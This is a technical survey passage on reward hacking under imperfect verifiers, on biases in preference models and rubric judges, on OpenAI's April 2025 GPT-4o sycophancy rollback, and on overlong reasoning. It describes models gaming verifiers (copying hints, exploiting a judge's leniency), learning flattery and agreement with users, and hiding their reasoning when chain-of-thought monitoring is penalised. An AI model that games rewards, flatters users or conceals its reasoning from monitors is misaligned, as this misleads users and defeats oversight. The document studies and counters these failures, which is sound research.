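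## Detecting and correcting wrongly rewarded answers

Khalifa and colleagues could count the hacks in their Countdown puzzles because they had a second, reliable reward that they did not use in training. Developers usually have only the verifier's reward, which can rise while the model gets worse.

Suppose a verifier accepts 50% of a model's responses, and 10% of the accepted ones are wrong. The model is then correct 45% of the time. If acceptance rises to 70% but half of the accepted responses are now wrong, the model is correct only 35% of the time, even though its average reward has gone up.

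Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. They divide responses into correct ones, hacks and rejected ones, and count every false positive as a hack, whether or not the model has learned to produce it. They also assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response. If $p$ is the share of responses that the verifier accepts and $q$ is the share of those that are hacks, the model is correct with probability $p(1-q)$. Correctness falls when

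$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. If 60% of responses are accepted and 30% of those are hacks, each extra percentage point of acceptance adds 0.7 points of correctness, and each extra point of hacked share removes 0.6. Correctness therefore falls if the hacked share rises more than about 1.2 times as fast as acceptance.

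### What makes the hacked share grow

Suppose a model chooses among one correct response, one hack and one rejected response, and training can adjust each separately. The update pushes up each accepted response in proportion to how often the model already chooses it. If the hack starts out more common than the correct response, its share of the accepted responses grows.

In a real model, responses share parameters, so making one more likely also affects others. For each group of responses, let $s$ be the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. With $G$ for correct responses, $H$ for hacks and $N$ for rejected ones, the hacked share grows exactly when

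$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. Leakage is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses, and negative if learning to do the task moves the model away from hacks. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It grows with $q$ because common hacks have more influence on the update.

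They tested this on a toy problem with eight prompts and 48 fixed responses to each. The verifier accepted two thirds of responses at the start of every run. The table, with the sums calculated from the paper's formulas, shows how the starting conditions affected the result:

| Hacked share at start | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rose |
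| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | +1.0 | Fell throughout |
| 30% | +1 | 1.2 | +2.2 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| 30% | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Rose |

The three runs that began with a 30% hacked share differed only in their rejected responses. These responses received no reward, but they affected whether hacking grew because they help determine which direction raises acceptance.

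The condition applies only to the current policy and can change as training continues. To calculate it, a developer would also have to know which accepted responses were hacks.

### What the training record can't show

Two hypothetical training runs have the same starting model, prompts, verifier and random choices, but every accepted response is correct in the first run and some are wrong in the second. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the software makes the same updates, and the records of every prompt, response, reward and parameter are identical. A monitor that uses only these records must raise an alarm in both runs or in neither. Moya and colleagues conclude that its detection rate can't exceed its false-alarm rate.

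Even if a monitor is told that hacks exist, it can't identify them from the record alone. Swapping the labels "correct" and "hack" across all accepted responses leaves the record unchanged, so any verdict on a response is wrong under one of the two labelings. Automatic correction based on the record also fails, because an update that removes hacks under one labeling removes correct responses under the other. A KL penalty can keep hacks rare if the reference model seldom produced them, but it doesn't distinguish them from correct responses either. It limits only how far the policy moves, so the policy can still move towards hacks.

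These results assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, which is unrealistic because answer checkers often do. Allowing for these false negatives doesn't help the monitor, because the same indistinguishable assignments remain possible. It also makes correction harder, since a model could produce fewer hacks and still become less accurate overall if it also stopped giving correct responses that the verifier had been rejecting.

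The assumption that the monitor has no outside knowledge of correctness matters much more. The proof treats any accepted response as possibly correct, even a list of train labels offered as a general rule or a program that returns 1 for every input. A person or model that understands the task can rule these out. Helff and colleagues' renaming test does so by checking whether a rule still works when the names change, as a real rule would. Hacking is therefore often detectable in practice, but only with evidence from outside the verifier's rewards, however many rewards are collected.

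### Auditing some of the accepted answers

An audit determines whether an accepted response is actually correct. The obvious correction is to make the hacks that audits find less likely, but this can also affect correct responses because they depend on many of the same parameters. In one of Moya and colleagues' toy experiments, this correction initially made both hacks and correct responses rarer.

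They therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate. If $g$ is the direction in which training raises acceptance and $h$ is the direction that makes the audited hacks more likely, the correction is

$$-\lambda\left(h - \frac{h\cdot g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. For a small step, acceptance grows as fast as it would have without the correction, so any probability taken from hacks must go to correct responses. The correction also has to be strong enough to outweigh the push towards hacks from the ordinary reward.

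The guarantee requires exact gradients and audits that cover every hack the policy produces, and real training has neither. Partial audits can still work if the hacks they find are similar enough to the ones they miss. For example, if a developer audits a random quarter of accepted responses, counting each discovered hack four times gives the right correction on average, although it may be wrong for any single batch.

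To test this, Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. They first trained the model to imitate a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO.

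With ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

The experiment was unusually favourable to auditing because every prompt offered the same shortcut, the model had already practised correct responses, and the audits made no mistakes. In the toy experiment with a neural network, when a fixed set of audits covered only a small share of the hacks, they remained common.

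Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses would also be expensive in a large run. DeepSeek's main run for R1-Zero produced more than five million responses, so if the verifier had accepted half of them, the developer would have needed over 650,000 audits. Only an automatic check could handle that many. If that check were reliable on every response, the developer could use it as the verifier instead.

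### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often the verifier makes mistakes can adjust the rewards without knowing which responses it misjudged. Cai and colleagues, in their paper on noisy verifiers, replace the verifier's reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}}$$

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 30%, an accepted response gets a corrected reward of 1.5 and a rejected one gets about −0.17. A correct response has a 70% chance of acceptance, so its average reward is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, or about 1. A wrong response averages 0. A perfect verifier would give the same averages. But when the two error rates add up to nearly 100%, the correction divides by a number close to zero, and the corrected rewards become very large and erratic.

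GRPO would cancel this correction, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns 1.5 and −0.17 into the same advantages as the original rewards of 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of the advantages.

Their other correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It weights accepted responses by FNR and rejected ones by FNR − 1, which are +0.3 and −0.7 here. Correct responses then have an average weight of 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, while wrong ones average −0.6. On average, the update only makes wrong responses less likely, but this has the same effect as training with accurate rewards at a lower learning rate.

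One way to estimate the false-negative rate during training is to send a random sample of rejected responses to a small model such as TinyV. Suppose the rule-based checker accepts 100 responses and rejects 200, and the small model overturns 4 of 20 sampled rejections. That suggests 40 of the 200 rejected responses were correct. If the 100 accepted responses were also correct, the checker rejected 40 of 140 correct responses, a false-negative rate of about 29%.

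In tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters, Cai and colleagues report that both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training with clean rewards, and that the second was more stable when errors were frequent. Both corrections assume that errors don't depend on what a response contains, although the researchers say the corrections remained effective under some kinds of noise that broke this assumption.

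Reward corrections based on a verifier's estimated error rates can't remove the incentive to use a reliable trick. In Egashira and colleagues' "python" experiment, the checker never rejected a correct response, so the correction formula gives every accepted response a reward of 1, whatever the false-positive rate. The trick would still receive the same reward as a correct answer. Error rates also change as the policy learns what the verifier accepts, so an estimate made before training can quickly go out of date.

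### Learning only from rejections

If the false-negative rate is zero, Cai and colleagues' second correction gives accepted responses a weight of 0 and rejected ones a weight of −1, so the model learns only from rejections. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) based their method NOPO on the same idea in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. NOPO suits verifiers whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances aren't. For example, 64.5% of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed the public tests for the TACO programming problems were still wrong.

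NOPO lowers the probability of rejected responses and never directly raises that of accepted ones. This downward push weakens as a response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, which keeps training from suppressing it indefinitely. NOPO also multiplies the push by the share of the group that the verifier accepted. In a group of eight with two accepted responses, the six rejected ones get a quarter of the full push. If the verifier rejects all eight, NOPO makes no update, because nothing indicates which responses should become more likely instead.

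The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on two sets of programming problems, in percent:

| Training | CodeContests, pass@1 | CodeContests, pass@16 | CodeContests, pass@512 | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.04 | 41.18 | 51.05 | 26.03 | 42.29 |
| GRPO | 37.23 | 43.75 | 48.54 | 29.40 | 41.71 |
| NOPO | 26.87 | 50.47 | 66.95 | 25.33 | 50.86 |

NOPO solved many more problems when it had hundreds of attempts, but with one attempt it was hardly better than the untrained model on CodeContests and slightly worse on LiveCodeBench. GRPO is the better choice when only one attempt is possible, even with the leaky tests. A rival method that gives accepted responses a small positive weight reached 63.60% on CodeContests at 512 attempts, so much of the improvement seems to come from emphasising rejections, and less from ignoring acceptances completely.

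NOPO also needs a verifier that catches most errors. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Xu and colleagues had each model search its own solutions for mistakes. Of the solutions Qwen3-4B rejected, 95.8% were wrong, but it caught only 12.5% of the wrong ones. NOPO still slightly outperformed GRPO with that model, but it did slightly worse than GRPO with Qwen3-8B, which caught only 8.8% of its wrong solutions.

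NOPO doesn't discourage hacks that pass the verifier, and as it makes rejected responses less likely, some of their probability can shift to those hacks. It also depends on rejections being right, but tests that demand a particular function name, like some in SWE-bench Verified, reject correct code that uses a different name.

### Testing a verifier before training

Developers can look for exploitable mistakes before a policy finds them. Ray did this by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. One faulty verifier checked requests to other software, such as an instruction to schedule a meeting. Adding checks one at a time reduced the number of wrong requests it accepted:

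| Requirements so far | Wrong requests accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| The tool name is right | 374 |
| The values are right | 187 |
| There are no extra fields | 124 |
| No field appears twice | 62 |
| The response contains only the request | 0 |

In 98 of 100 trials, a simple automatic search took at most two tries to find a wrong request that the original verifier accepted, and it never took more than four. It found none that the strict version accepted. But Ray wrote the set of responses that the search drew from and trained no language model, so a real policy might find mistakes that these tests missed.

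A low error count can also be misleading. One existing checker accepted none of Ray's 80 wrong requests, but only because it couldn't read any of them, so it might have rejected correct requests in the same format.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained models to explain security decisions and measured each verifier's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two responses, with ties counting as half. A verifier that checked only whether the stated decision was right had a selection error of 50.4%, no better than chance, because good and bad explanations usually stated the same decision. A verifier that ignored irrelevant factors had an error of 20.8%.

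They also checked whether each verifier scored responses too high or too low overall. In their main experiments, a given amount of ranking error did about 2.3 times as much damage when the verifier scored too high. Scoring too high can reward bad behavior that the policy then learns, while scoring too low mostly leaves good responses under-rewarded.

The ranking test predicted the kind of failure better than the size of the failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model trained with the verifier that ignored irrelevant factors finished about 0.22 points below one trained on the exact measure. In ten runs with a second implementation, the gap was between 0.02 and 0.10. The researchers tried several explanations for the difference between the two implementations, but none accounted for it.

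### Hardening judges and checking during training

Giving a judge model less to decide can make it harder to fool. Arunkumar and colleagues asked a judge only to identify which factors an explanation cited, and a program then calculated the score. The policy reached 0.865 on the exact measure, compared with an average of 0.871 when trained directly on that measure. This was a single run with one judge, and listing factors is much easier than assessing a long mathematical argument.

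Developers can also teach a judge to reject phrases that have fooled it, but a fixed list probably isn't enough. When Ray slightly altered the responses that had fooled his faulty programs, every altered response in the next round also fooled them. Developers therefore need to test the improved judge on new variations as well as the examples used to improve it.

These tests can miss faults in any verifier, so developers should also compare its rewards with a more trusted check at intervals during training. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as this check, and it rated the policy's answers lower as the policy learned to fool the verifier used for training. Auditing 100 accepted responses every 100 steps would mean checking about 10,400 responses over a run as long as DeepSeek's. A random sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one hack if 5% of accepted responses were hacks, but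 it would miss them all about 37% of the time if only 1% were.

Such checks have to continue throughout the run. In Helff and colleagues' experiment, hacking appeared only after about 250 steps, and in Wu and Tang's it declined and then returned. The trusted check should also stay out of the reward, because otherwise the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes as well.

Monitors can also read the chain of thought for signs of cheating, but penalising suspicious reasoning text can teach a model to hide it.

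### Why a more accurate verifier may improve training little

GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group, so a verifier can give badly inaccurate scores and still train a model well. Arunkumar and colleagues saw this with a verifier that used an outdated security policy with one rule missing. It scored the trained models more than 0.3 points too low, but they reached 0.875 and 0.840 on the exact measure, about the same as the 0.838 and 0.905 reached by models trained on that measure.

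An accurate verifier can also be useless for training if it gives every response in a group the same reward. The verifier that checked only the stated decision soon gave full marks to every response in most groups, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Checking the decision more accurately wouldn't have helped.

Random mistakes in the reward mostly slow training, so removing a few of them has little effect. If the false-positive and false-negative rates total 10%, halving both raises the average reward gap between correct and wrong responses only from 0.90 to 0.95.

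The verifier errors that remain after correction may be the most harmful ones. Suppose a verifier accepts 10 of every 100 wrong responses, nine because of scattered errors and one because it contains a particular phrase. Fixing all the scattered errors would cut the false-positive rate to 1%, but the policy could still learn to write the phrase every time. Correcting the verifier's response to the phrase instead would lower the rate only to 9%, but it would remove the error most likely to ruin training.

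## Biases that preference models learn from their data

People ask reasoning models for medical advice, explanations of research and help with personal problems, and no program can check the answers to many of these requests. Developers therefore combine verifiable rewards with learned ones. DeepSeek did this late in R1's training, and OpenAI uses reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like a response. Some judges compare an answer with a reference, but a preference model learns only from people's past choices, so it can also learn any habits of style that the chosen responses share.

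### From comparisons to scores

Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A preference model, which most papers call a reward model, gives each response a score $r$. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer the first response:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If annotators choose the longer of two otherwise similar answers 62% of the time, training will fit a length bonus of about 0.5, because a lead of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% chance.

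Annotators may have good reasons for choosing longer responses. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, point out that annotators are instructed to favour informative responses, which are usually longer. The data record only which response won, so a preference model can learn to reward length instead of information.

Reinforcement learning then turns a mild preference into a strong tendency. Under the ideal policy described earlier, a bonus of 0.5 for length multiplies a long response's weight by $e^{0.5/\beta}$, or about 148 when the KL weight $\beta$ is 0.1. A model that used to write long and short answers equally often would write long ones more than 99% of the time. GRPO also enlarges small differences when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of eight equally good answers get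 the length bonus, the long answers have an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1, the same advantages that four correct and four wrong answers would get.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used a preference model to pick the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts. They trained language models on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred response more likely without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers became 20% longer on average and Gemma-2-9b's 28% longer, though some of the extra text may have been useful. Chains of thought can also grow longer under GRPO without a preference model, for other reasons.

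### Testing one bias at a time

Longer answers often contain more information, so a correlation between length and score doesn't show that length itself raises the score. To isolate such effects, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, created pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. A language model first rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both answers in a pair were rewrites, so neither had an advantage from polishing alone. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better.

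Four preference models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. Coin flips would disagree on about half, and the models disagreed more often than that on jargon and vagueness. They chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, so disagreement was low. Three commercial language models used as judges did worse on flattery, choosing the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

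Bharadwaj and colleagues found some of these preferences in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one response contained a list, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates correspond to bonuses of about 0.64 for lists and 0.18 for jargon, so the models' strong preference for jargon seems to exaggerate a weak pattern in the data. Across all five features, having more of the feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

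To repair the models, the researchers took training comparisons in which neither response showed a bias and had GPT-4o add the bias to the losing response. The original winner still won, so further training on these pairs taught the models not to reward the added feature. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements of 22.8 points on vagueness and 17.1 on jargon. The improvement on length was only 3.4 points.

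Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. With 100 pairs per feature, changes this small could be due to chance. The researchers attribute them to overcorrection, because the original preference models already chose flattering answers less often than people did. A developer who wants less flattery than people choose might welcome that change, although it counts as an error on this measure.

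### Confidence, agreement and familiar styles

Attempts to remove a bias have sometimes reversed it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five preference models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. On school maths problems, they compared incorrect solutions with short and long versions of correct ones. An older model favoured longer correct solutions, but several newer ones penalized them and so sometimes preferred a shorter wrong solution. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length.

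All five models also rewarded confidence. They gave a wrong answer a lower score when the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure" before it. Adding the phrase to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy in picking them over wrong ones by an average of 22.6%. Training a policy with these scores would reward it for sounding certain even when it was likely to be wrong.

Fein and colleagues tested whether preference models favor answers that agree with the user, using only questions that each model could answer correctly. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. The model that did so 58% of the time also agreed with correct suggestions 99.6% of the time, so its apparent skill when the suggestion was correct may have been largely agreement with the user.

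They found a weaker effect for writing style. To measure how closely each of 4,800 responses matched the style of each of ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, they calculated how probable the response was under that model compared with the others. The correlation between this measure and the preference models' scores averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. It was positive for some styles and negative for others.

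Malik and colleagues found that preference models rank text from their own base model's family slightly higher. If a developer trains a policy with a preference model from the same family, part of the policy's score may therefore reflect the family's style.

Fein and colleagues could reduce some of these biases without retraining. For hedging, they compared the preference model's internal activations on hedged and direct answers and found the average direction $p$ that separates them, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from each activation vector $h$ before the model calculated its score:

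$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This also worked for length and for an answer's position in a list. It didn't solve the agreement problem, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or had other drawbacks.

### Why removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a preference model, with and without a penalty for each token. The penalty shortened the responses as intended but also changed other behaviour:

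| Measure after training | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the damage. This probably happened because hedging takes extra words and preference models already score it lower, so a length penalty further trains the policy to leave it out.

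The mathematics of the ideal policy shows how this can happen even if the reward for confidence stays the same. Suppose a preference model adds 0.5 for each standard deviation of length and 0.5 for each standard deviation of confidence. In the original policy's responses, the two features are normally distributed with a correlation of −0.6, so longer answers tend to be less confident. Training then raises average confidence by

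$$\frac{0.5 + 0.5 \times (-0.6)}{\beta} = \frac{0.2}{\beta}$$

standard deviations. If the developer removes the length bonus, the increase becomes 0.5/β, which is two and a half times as large. Replacing the bonus with an equally large penalty makes it 0.8/β. The preference for long answers had been limiting the growth of confidence.

The size of this effect depends on how length and confidence vary together in the policy's own responses, and testing the preference model on a fixed set of other responses can't show that. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction, with identical results on a fixed test set, can succeed with one starting policy and do harm with another, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. They recommend optimising at least two different policies against the corrected preference model, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy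 as well as quality.

The training experiment used one small policy and one preference model, with four runs at each penalty. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy came from overconfidence, since shorter answers may also have left out reasoning that helped the model recall facts.

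### Comparing the corrections

Developers can change the comparisons used for training, change how the preference model learns from them, or adjust the finished model's scores. Shinoda and colleagues compared three methods for adjusting the scores. The first, a length penalty, subtracts a fixed amount per character. The second uses regression to estimate the effect of length on the score and subtracts that effect. The third, their own, finds neurons whose activity varies with stylistic features and fixes those neurons at their median values.

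The table gives their results for one preference model. The first two columns show its accuracy on RM-Bench when the better answer has the more elaborate style and when the worse answer does. The last two show how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after training on the preference model's choices, beat GPT-4 Turbo in a language model's judgment, with and without an adjustment for length:

| Correction | Better answer more elaborate (%) | Worse answer more elaborate (%) | Win rate, adjusted for length (%) | Plain win rate (%) |
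|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.43 | 49.82 | 37.78 | 49.74 |
| Length penalty | 82.39 | 59.55 | 44.03 | 46.88 |
| Regression on length | 59.64 | 80.07 | 43.11 | 47.07 |
| Neuron adjustment | 88.95 | 49.04 | 39.49 | 51.19 |

The regression largely reversed the preference for elaborate answers. The neuron adjustment avoided that trade-off mainly because it changed scores on RM-Bench very little, but the policy trained with it had the best unadjusted win rate. The simple length penalty gave the best length-adjusted win rate.

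Lamparth and colleagues tested a regression of this kind on five preference models. With all prompts pooled, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037, but within individual prompts, four of the five models ended up favouring shorter responses. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts matters more for training.

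Li and colleagues instead correct the preference model while it is learning. A second network tries to predict a bias, such as which response is longer, from the preference model's internal representation of the pair. Training penalizes the preference model for making that prediction easy. This can remove more complicated relationships than a linear correction can, but developers have to retrain the preference model for each set of biases.

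A newer method, from *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), edits only the final step of the preference model, which turns its internal representation into a score. The method chooses which biases to correct for each new dataset. Across five preference models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the part of RM-Bench where the worse answer is more elaborate. A rival method that retrains the model reached 56.8%. Reversing the bias would also raise this score, as the regression did, so the researchers limited how much accuracy each edit could lose on ordinary comparisons.

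They also trained policies with an edited preference model. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as a separate judge, rated the policies' responses as less wordy and less flattering but similar in quality. Such tests are still uncommon. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

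On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback to the previous version the next day.

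The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user ratings can favour agreeable responses. This explanation resembles bias substitution, because changing one part of the reward let an existing tendency grow. But OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

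The checks before release also failed. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process and went ahead with the update. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't easily detect flattery, because users may like being flattered. OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

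### Rubrics and judges that misread them

In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that as a policy trains against a learned preference model, its true quality first rises with the model's score, then falls while the score keeps climbing. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

Rubrics are a more recent attempt to make learned rewards explicit. A rubric lists criteria for a particular prompt, such as mentioning a drug's main side effect, and a judge model decides whether the response meets each one. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $s_k$ is 1 when the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise, the usual reward is

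$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

If a rubric has three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets the first and third gets 0.7. Developers can see where the reward came from, but the judge may still credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. To study the judge's errors, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Every 25 steps, they found the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit and used three frontier models to check each credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

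With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria, so its error rate on fixed responses did little to predict the rise. Both judges made similar mistakes, such as giving credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion or discussed the right topic without making the required claim.

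Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had described. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to apply the same kind of rubric more accurately. On a separate set of medical questions, the model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, its score from Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

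As a remedy, the researchers ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, the same ones for every response in a group. A trick that satisfied one criterion could then no longer earn a reward every time. The science score still fell, but only to about 53%. Stopping the original run near its peak would have preserved more quality, but the developer would have needed a better judge to know when to stop.

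Rubric judges can also have the biases of ordinary preference models. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that adds such biases to a judge so that researchers can study when a policy starts to exploit them.

### Rubrics that omit what matters

A better judge can't correct for a criterion missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's responses before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. Strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, but those that rated overall quality without it preferred the original model's.

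The trained model's responses had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The researchers suspect this is because many criteria reward a response for mentioning something. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and a response meets six, adding a paragraph that meets two more raises its reward from 0.6 to 0.8. A false statement in that paragraph does not lower the reward unless another criterion covers it.

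Their evidence for this explanation is a correlation. Responses that met more of these criteria tended to be longer, make more claims and get lower ratings from models that judged without the rubric. Those models may also have had their own bias towards shorter answers. Their reward formula allows criteria with negative weights, which lower the reward when a response has a specified fault, but the datasets they trained on contained no such criteria.

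## Why longer reasoning can end in a wrong answer

Reasoning models usually do much better on hard problems when they write a chain of thought than when they answer immediately. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured the difference by making models skip the reasoning. Qwen3 answered 25.0% of AIME 2025 problems correctly without reasoning and 58.3% with it, and InternS1, another open model, went from 11.1% to 38.9%. These figures are rough because the competition has only 30 problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, reasoning raised Qwen3's score by 19 points and InternS1's by 27.

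Lengthening a single chain of reasoning is one of several ways a model can use extra computation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes it from sampling several complete responses and choosing between them, and from searching over partial responses. These methods fail in different ways, so evidence that long chains can end in wrong answers isn't evidence against extra computation in general.

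### Why small errors don't simply multiply

A simple calculation makes long chains look hopeless. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the answer. A chain of 100 steps then succeeds with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

and a chain of 1,000 steps almost never does.

Real chains do much better than this. Qwen3's responses to the AIME 2025 problems averaged about 370 steps, if each line of text counts as a step. The formula predicts a success rate of about 2% for a chain of that length, but Qwen3 got 58.3%. Its accuracy per step may be higher than 99%, but the formula's assumptions are also wrong.

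A model can check its work. If it makes an error in 1% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of those errors, 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and a 100-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time. An error in an approach that the model later abandons doesn't affect the answer either.

Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose a model writes ten chains of 100 steps and makes ten errors, all in one chain where it misread the problem. It gets 99% of its steps right, and 90% of its chains succeed, compared with the 37% expected if each step had an independent 1% chance of error.

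A model that misread a problem may well misread it again when it checks its answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which models' reflection mostly confirmed the answer they already had. It also cites evidence that reasoning models outperform base models mainly by trying more varied approaches, and less by making each step more accurate. A longer chain can therefore be more or less reliable, depending on whether the extra steps fix more errors than they introduce.

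### Why wrong answers are often longer

Discussions of "overthinking" often mix up three claims. One is that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. Another is that forcing a model to keep reasoning makes it less accurate. The strongest is that when a model writes a long chain on its own, the length causes the wrong answer.

There is good evidence that wrong answers tend to be longer. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), for example, reports that shorter answers are more accurate on average. But this could be true even if length did no harm, because models write more about hard problems. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern in every dataset it examined, for models with and without reasoning training.

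Suppose a model always writes 1,000 tokens on an easy problem and is right 90% of the time, and always writes 8,000 tokens on a hard problem and is right 30% of the time. After 100 attempts at each, its wrong answers average 7,125 tokens and its right answers 2,750, even though the length of a response had no effect on whether it was right.

In one test in *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) grouped responses by the length the model had chosen itself. Accuracy fell from 54.2% for responses of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens to 47.3% for those of 12,000 to 16,000. They took this as confirmation that these long chains cause errors. But they don't appear to have compared responses to the same problem, so accuracy may have fallen because the longer responses were to harder problems.

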